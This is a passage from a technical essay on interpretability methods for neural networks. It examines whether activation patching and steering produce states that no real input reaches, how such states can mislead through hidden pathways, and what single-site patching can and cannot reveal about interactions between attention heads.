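It is harder to say that a state is unlikely without choosing coordinates. Invertible re-coding preserves the share of inputs whose states fall in a given region, but it can change the probability density at a point. Suppose a site holds a number h between 0 and 1 with density 2h. The density is 0.2 at h = 0.1 and 1.8 at h = 0.9, so the second value looks more typical. If the site stores h⁴ instead, the densities at the corresponding points are 50 and about 0.62, so the first looks more typical. *Perfect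 Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a suitable map can give each point any density we like. But the changes that a transformer's weights can absorb at the usual sites are affine. They multiply every density by the same factor, so they preserve the ranking of states by density.

Comparisons of distance hold under fewer reparameterizations. Suppose the real state is (0, 0), one method produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 2). The first method is closer, but if we multiply the first coordinate by 3, the distances become 3 and 2, and the second method is closer. The earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that one set of points has to travel to match another, has the same problem. Rotations and uniform scaling don't change comparisons based on it, so these comparisons don't depend on how a residual stream with RMSNorm is parameterized,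 but they can depend on the parameterization at the final hidden state or in an attention head's values.

Exact reachability is thus invariant but excludes nearly everything, while the usual graded measures depend on coordinates to some extent.

### Discs and boxes

Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates often produces a state outside the natural range, even when the real states fill a simple shape. Suppose the real states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of the source state (1, 0) into the base state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, √2 ≈ 1.41 from the center. For a disc of any radius, such a patch can land at most √2 times the radius from the center.

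A set of states is closed under coordinate patching only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. We can build any such combination by starting from a state in the set and patching in the chosen values one coordinate at a time. If patching never leaves the set, the combination must belong to it. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are closed in this way. Some non-convex sets are too, such as a rectangular grid of separate points.

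The exemption for boxes depends on the coordinates. Rotating a square with corners at (±1, ±1) by 45 degrees gives a diamond whose corners include (√2, 0) and (0, √2). Replacing the first coordinate of (0, √2) with that of (√2, 0) gives (√2, √2), which is outside the diamond. Patches would still stay inside if the coordinates ran parallel to the diamond's sides. In general, a patch is guaranteed to stay inside exactly when every value of the part it replaces occurs with every value of the part it keeps.

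The part that a subspace interchange keeps depends on the reference as well as the target. Suppose the real states are (s + t, t), where s and t each range from 0 to 1. With base (0, 0) and source (2, 1), an orthogonal patch of the first coordinate gives (2, 0), which never occurs. An oblique patch that transfers only the difference between the two coordinates gives (1, 0), which is the real state for s = 1 and t = 0. A search limited to orthogonal patches can therefore make unreal states unavoidable, even when an oblique patch would avoid them. For the disc, no choice of directions keeps every patched state among the real ones.

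### How far common methods go

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods move a model's states from its natural ones. The first adds a difference of means to the states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second replaces that model's states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, and the third is Boundless DAS in the setting of its original experiment. For all three, the earth mover's distance between modified and natural states exceeded the distance between comparable sets of natural states. They took these measurements in the residual stream, where rotating the model wouldn't change them.

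They call a divergence *harmless* or *pernicious* depending on the claim the experiment is meant to support, and they don't conclude that the methods are invalid.

A divergence is usually harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. It can also be harmless if those layers use only a variable's sign. Suppose such a variable equals 2 when a second variable is high and 1 when the second is low. A patch can set the first variable to 1 while the second is high, which never happens naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the output is the same as with 2. If we only want to know which directions control the output, this mismatch doesn't matter.

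The pernicious cases involve hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on real inputs but that the patch activates. In one example, four numbers feed three ReLU neurons, and a positive total means class A. The third neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

- The real class-A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The first activates only the first neuron, and the second activates only the second.
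- The real class-B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). They activate no neurons.
- The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and a total of 0.5.

The decision changes to class A, as intended, but the whole effect comes from the third neuron, which no real state activates. Adding the same vector to the other class-B state also changes the decision, but through the first neuron, which real class-A states activate.

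Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point among the mixtures of real class-A states. The change of decision then disappears, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused it. But this test is too strict here. Both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two real class-A states, and the network gives that average a total of zero, so the test also removes the effect that used an ordinary neuron. They also suggest checking which ReLU neurons the patch switches on, and this check distinguishes the two cases. It doesn't depend on how the layer is written, because a positive rescaling can't turn an inactive neuron into an active one.

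A hidden pathway can also change behavior only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, later layers add a context value to the third neuron's output, and the network outputs class C if the sum is large enough. With a context value of 0, the patched state gives class A as intended, so a test using only that context would miss the pathway's effect. With a context value of 0.9, the patched state gives class C, although real states of the layer can do so only when the context value exceeds 1.25.

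Real models show a similar sensitivity to context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering a model along one direction pushed it toward answering "yes" to factual questions when the context was empty, but toward "no" after a conversation about chakras. There is no evidence linking this reversal to unreachable states, but it is a good reason to test interventions in more than one context.

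### Training patches to stay close

Grant and colleagues add a term called the counterfactual latent loss to the DAS objective to reduce divergence. For each interchange, they average real states in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patched state should have. The loss penalizes the squared distance between the patched state and this average, and rewards a high cosine similarity between them.

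In the Boundless DAS experiment, a small weight on this term lowered the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. Another version of the term applies only to the subspaces holding the variables. In an artificial task with ten classes, replacing the ordinary DAS objective with this version lowered the distance along the two meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 0.99 for both. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes with a different spacing. Across 30 trained alignments, the distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. But these runs used different objectives, so part of the correlation may only reflect which objective worked better.

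The average of real states is not always a good target. In the ReLU example, the average of the two class-A states isn't classified as class A. The loss also depends on the coordinates. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the loss, but making every state ten times longer multiplies the squared distance by 100 and leaves the cosine similarity the same, so the same weight on the loss would have a different effect. Grant and colleagues point out that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

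### What single-site patching cannot distinguish

Staying close to ordinary states also limits what patching can show, because an experiment can distinguish two mechanisms only in states where their predictions differ. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) work out what this means for patching one site at a time.

Suppose head A feeds head B, and the numbers a and b summarize their respective outputs. Let b = 2a + 1, with a = 0 and b = 1 in the unpatched run. One hypothesis is that the network outputs a + b, and a rival is that it outputs a + b + a(b − 2a − 1).

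| Experiment | a | b | First hypothesis | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 3, let B recompute | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Set B to 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Set A to 3, hold B at 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −14 |
| Set A to 3 and B to 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | −2 |

The rival's extra term is zero whenever head A keeps its base value or head B recomputes its output, so no single-site patch can reveal it, and we have to control both heads at once.

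Kadu and colleagues count how many such terms there are when the connections between sites are affine, as here. Polynomials of degree up to 3 in two variables have 10 independent terms, and single-site patching determines only 7 combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five sites, it determines 16 combinations of 56 terms, which leaves 71.4% undetermined. Fewer terms go undetected with other kinds of connection. If A's output passes through a normalization on its way to B, only terms of degree 5 or more can go undetected, and if it passes through a softmax or a gate, no polynomial terms can go undetected.

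They caution that these exact results hold in the coordinates they chose. Shifting or rescaling a and b separately doesn't change the counts. But if we describe B's output by b³ instead of b, the recomputed states lie on a curve instead of a line. By their theorem, the simplest term that single-site patching can miss then has degree 4, so it would miss no cubic polynomial. The result changes because "cubic" now refers to a different set of hypotheses, even though the experiment is the same.

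In trained models the connections are not exactly affine, so single-site patching only partly hides interactions between sites. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In every run, single-site patching could in principle distinguish all the cubic hypotheses. But in 171 runs, the interaction term that the connection predicts was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both sites together than when they patched only one. In 180 runs, this increase was larger than for 95% of random terms. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data. It measures how visible an interaction would be and does not establish that the models contain one.

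They then measured one interaction directly. In the table, setting B to 4 raises the output by 3 under both hypotheses when A has its base value. When A has been set to 3, setting B to 4 still raises the output by 3 under the first hypothesis, but by 12 under the rival. The difference between the two effects, which they call the transport contrast, is 0 for the first hypothesis and 9 for the rival. The contrast uses only outputs from whole-site replacements, so it doesn't change if we re-code each head's output separately.

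They applied this to GPT-2 Small on a task with two names, pairing heads that encode the name position with the later heads that pick the name. In the median run, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, averaged (as a root mean square) over the tested states. The largest deviation in a single state had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates. They still call the result exploratory because most of the control heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise for a conclusive comparison.

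The experiment fixed the later head's output, so it couldn't test whether the earlier head changes what the later one writes. But the network combined the two heads' outputs nearly additively, even though ordinary prompts almost certainly never produce these exact pairs. This is some evidence against treating every unnatural combination as suspect.

### Latent structure or artifact

Some researchers defend effects measured in states that no input produces as facts about the network, because its weights determine an output for every internal state, reachable or not. Wu and colleagues took this position on dormant pathways in their reply to Makelov and colleagues. Causal experiments in general don't require unreachable states, though Mueller's definition of a counterfactual activation may seem to support this position. The definition covers any value that a component would not take on the given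 input without intervention, so all causal experiments involve unnatural values, but a value that is unnatural for one input can be ordinary for another.

Mishra and colleagues, however, warn that conclusions drawn from states that no input produces may not reflect any computation the model can carry out under ordinary prompting. Grant and colleagues say it is unclear what the patch in their ReLU example reveals about the model's natural mechanisms.

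Researchers had a similar dispute about input features. Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among the features, and one way to compute them is to splice together features from different examples. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that two models with identical predictions on all real data can then get different explanations. In one experiment, a model altered to hide its dependence on sex agreed with the original on 98.5% of the data, but its Shapley values, computed from spliced examples, gave sex no credit. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves more generally that if the data occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, then for any explanation we choose, some classifier agrees with the original on all the data and yields that explanation.

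The same thing can happen inside a network. Grant and colleagues describe a layer with the output h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input and therefore cancel. A second network with the same hidden states but the output (h₃ + h₄)/2 agrees with the first on every input. Both output 1 for the base state (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 for the source state (3, 3, −1, −1). Patching only h₂ from the source into the base gives the state (1, 3, 1, 1). The first network now outputs −1, as though h₂ encoded the decision, while the second still outputs 1. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

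This doesn't contradict the proof that whole-site patching is invariant, because that proof doesn't require the patched state to be reachable. Replacing h₃ with h₃ + 2(h₁ − h₂) is an invertible change of coordinates that turns the first network into the second. Because h₁ = h₂ on every input, the change leaves every real state unchanged, so nobody could detect it from the states of ordinary runs. It still alters the effect of patching h₂, because it mixes h₂ with coordinates that the patch holds fixed.

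This problem would go away if we allowed only patches that leave the complete layer in a state that some input produces. The output would then be the network's ordinary output on that input, so two networks with the same hidden states and the same behavior would always agree. This restriction would also remove the free choices in Sutter and colleagues' construction, which all involve states that no input produces. But the remaining patches could show only how the layer divides up its information and what the later layers do on ordinary inputs.

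Whether it is a fault that patches can separate networks with identical behavior depends on the claim:

- *Which information decides the output on ordinary prompts.* Here it is a fault. In the first network, h₂ never affects the decision on a real input, because h₁ always cancels it. A claim that the network decides by reading h₂ would be wrong even though the patch supports it.
- *Which behaviors a prompt can trigger.* Here too it is a fault, because a patched or steered state may have no prompt that produces it.
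- *How the parts are connected.* Here it is the point. In the earlier example with two stored copies of an input, only a state in which the copies differ can show which one the network reads.
- *What happens after someone edits the network.* Again it is the point, because the edited network may itself pass through states that the original never produced. Deleting h₂ changes the first network's output on the base input from 1 to 2 and leaves the second network's output at 1.
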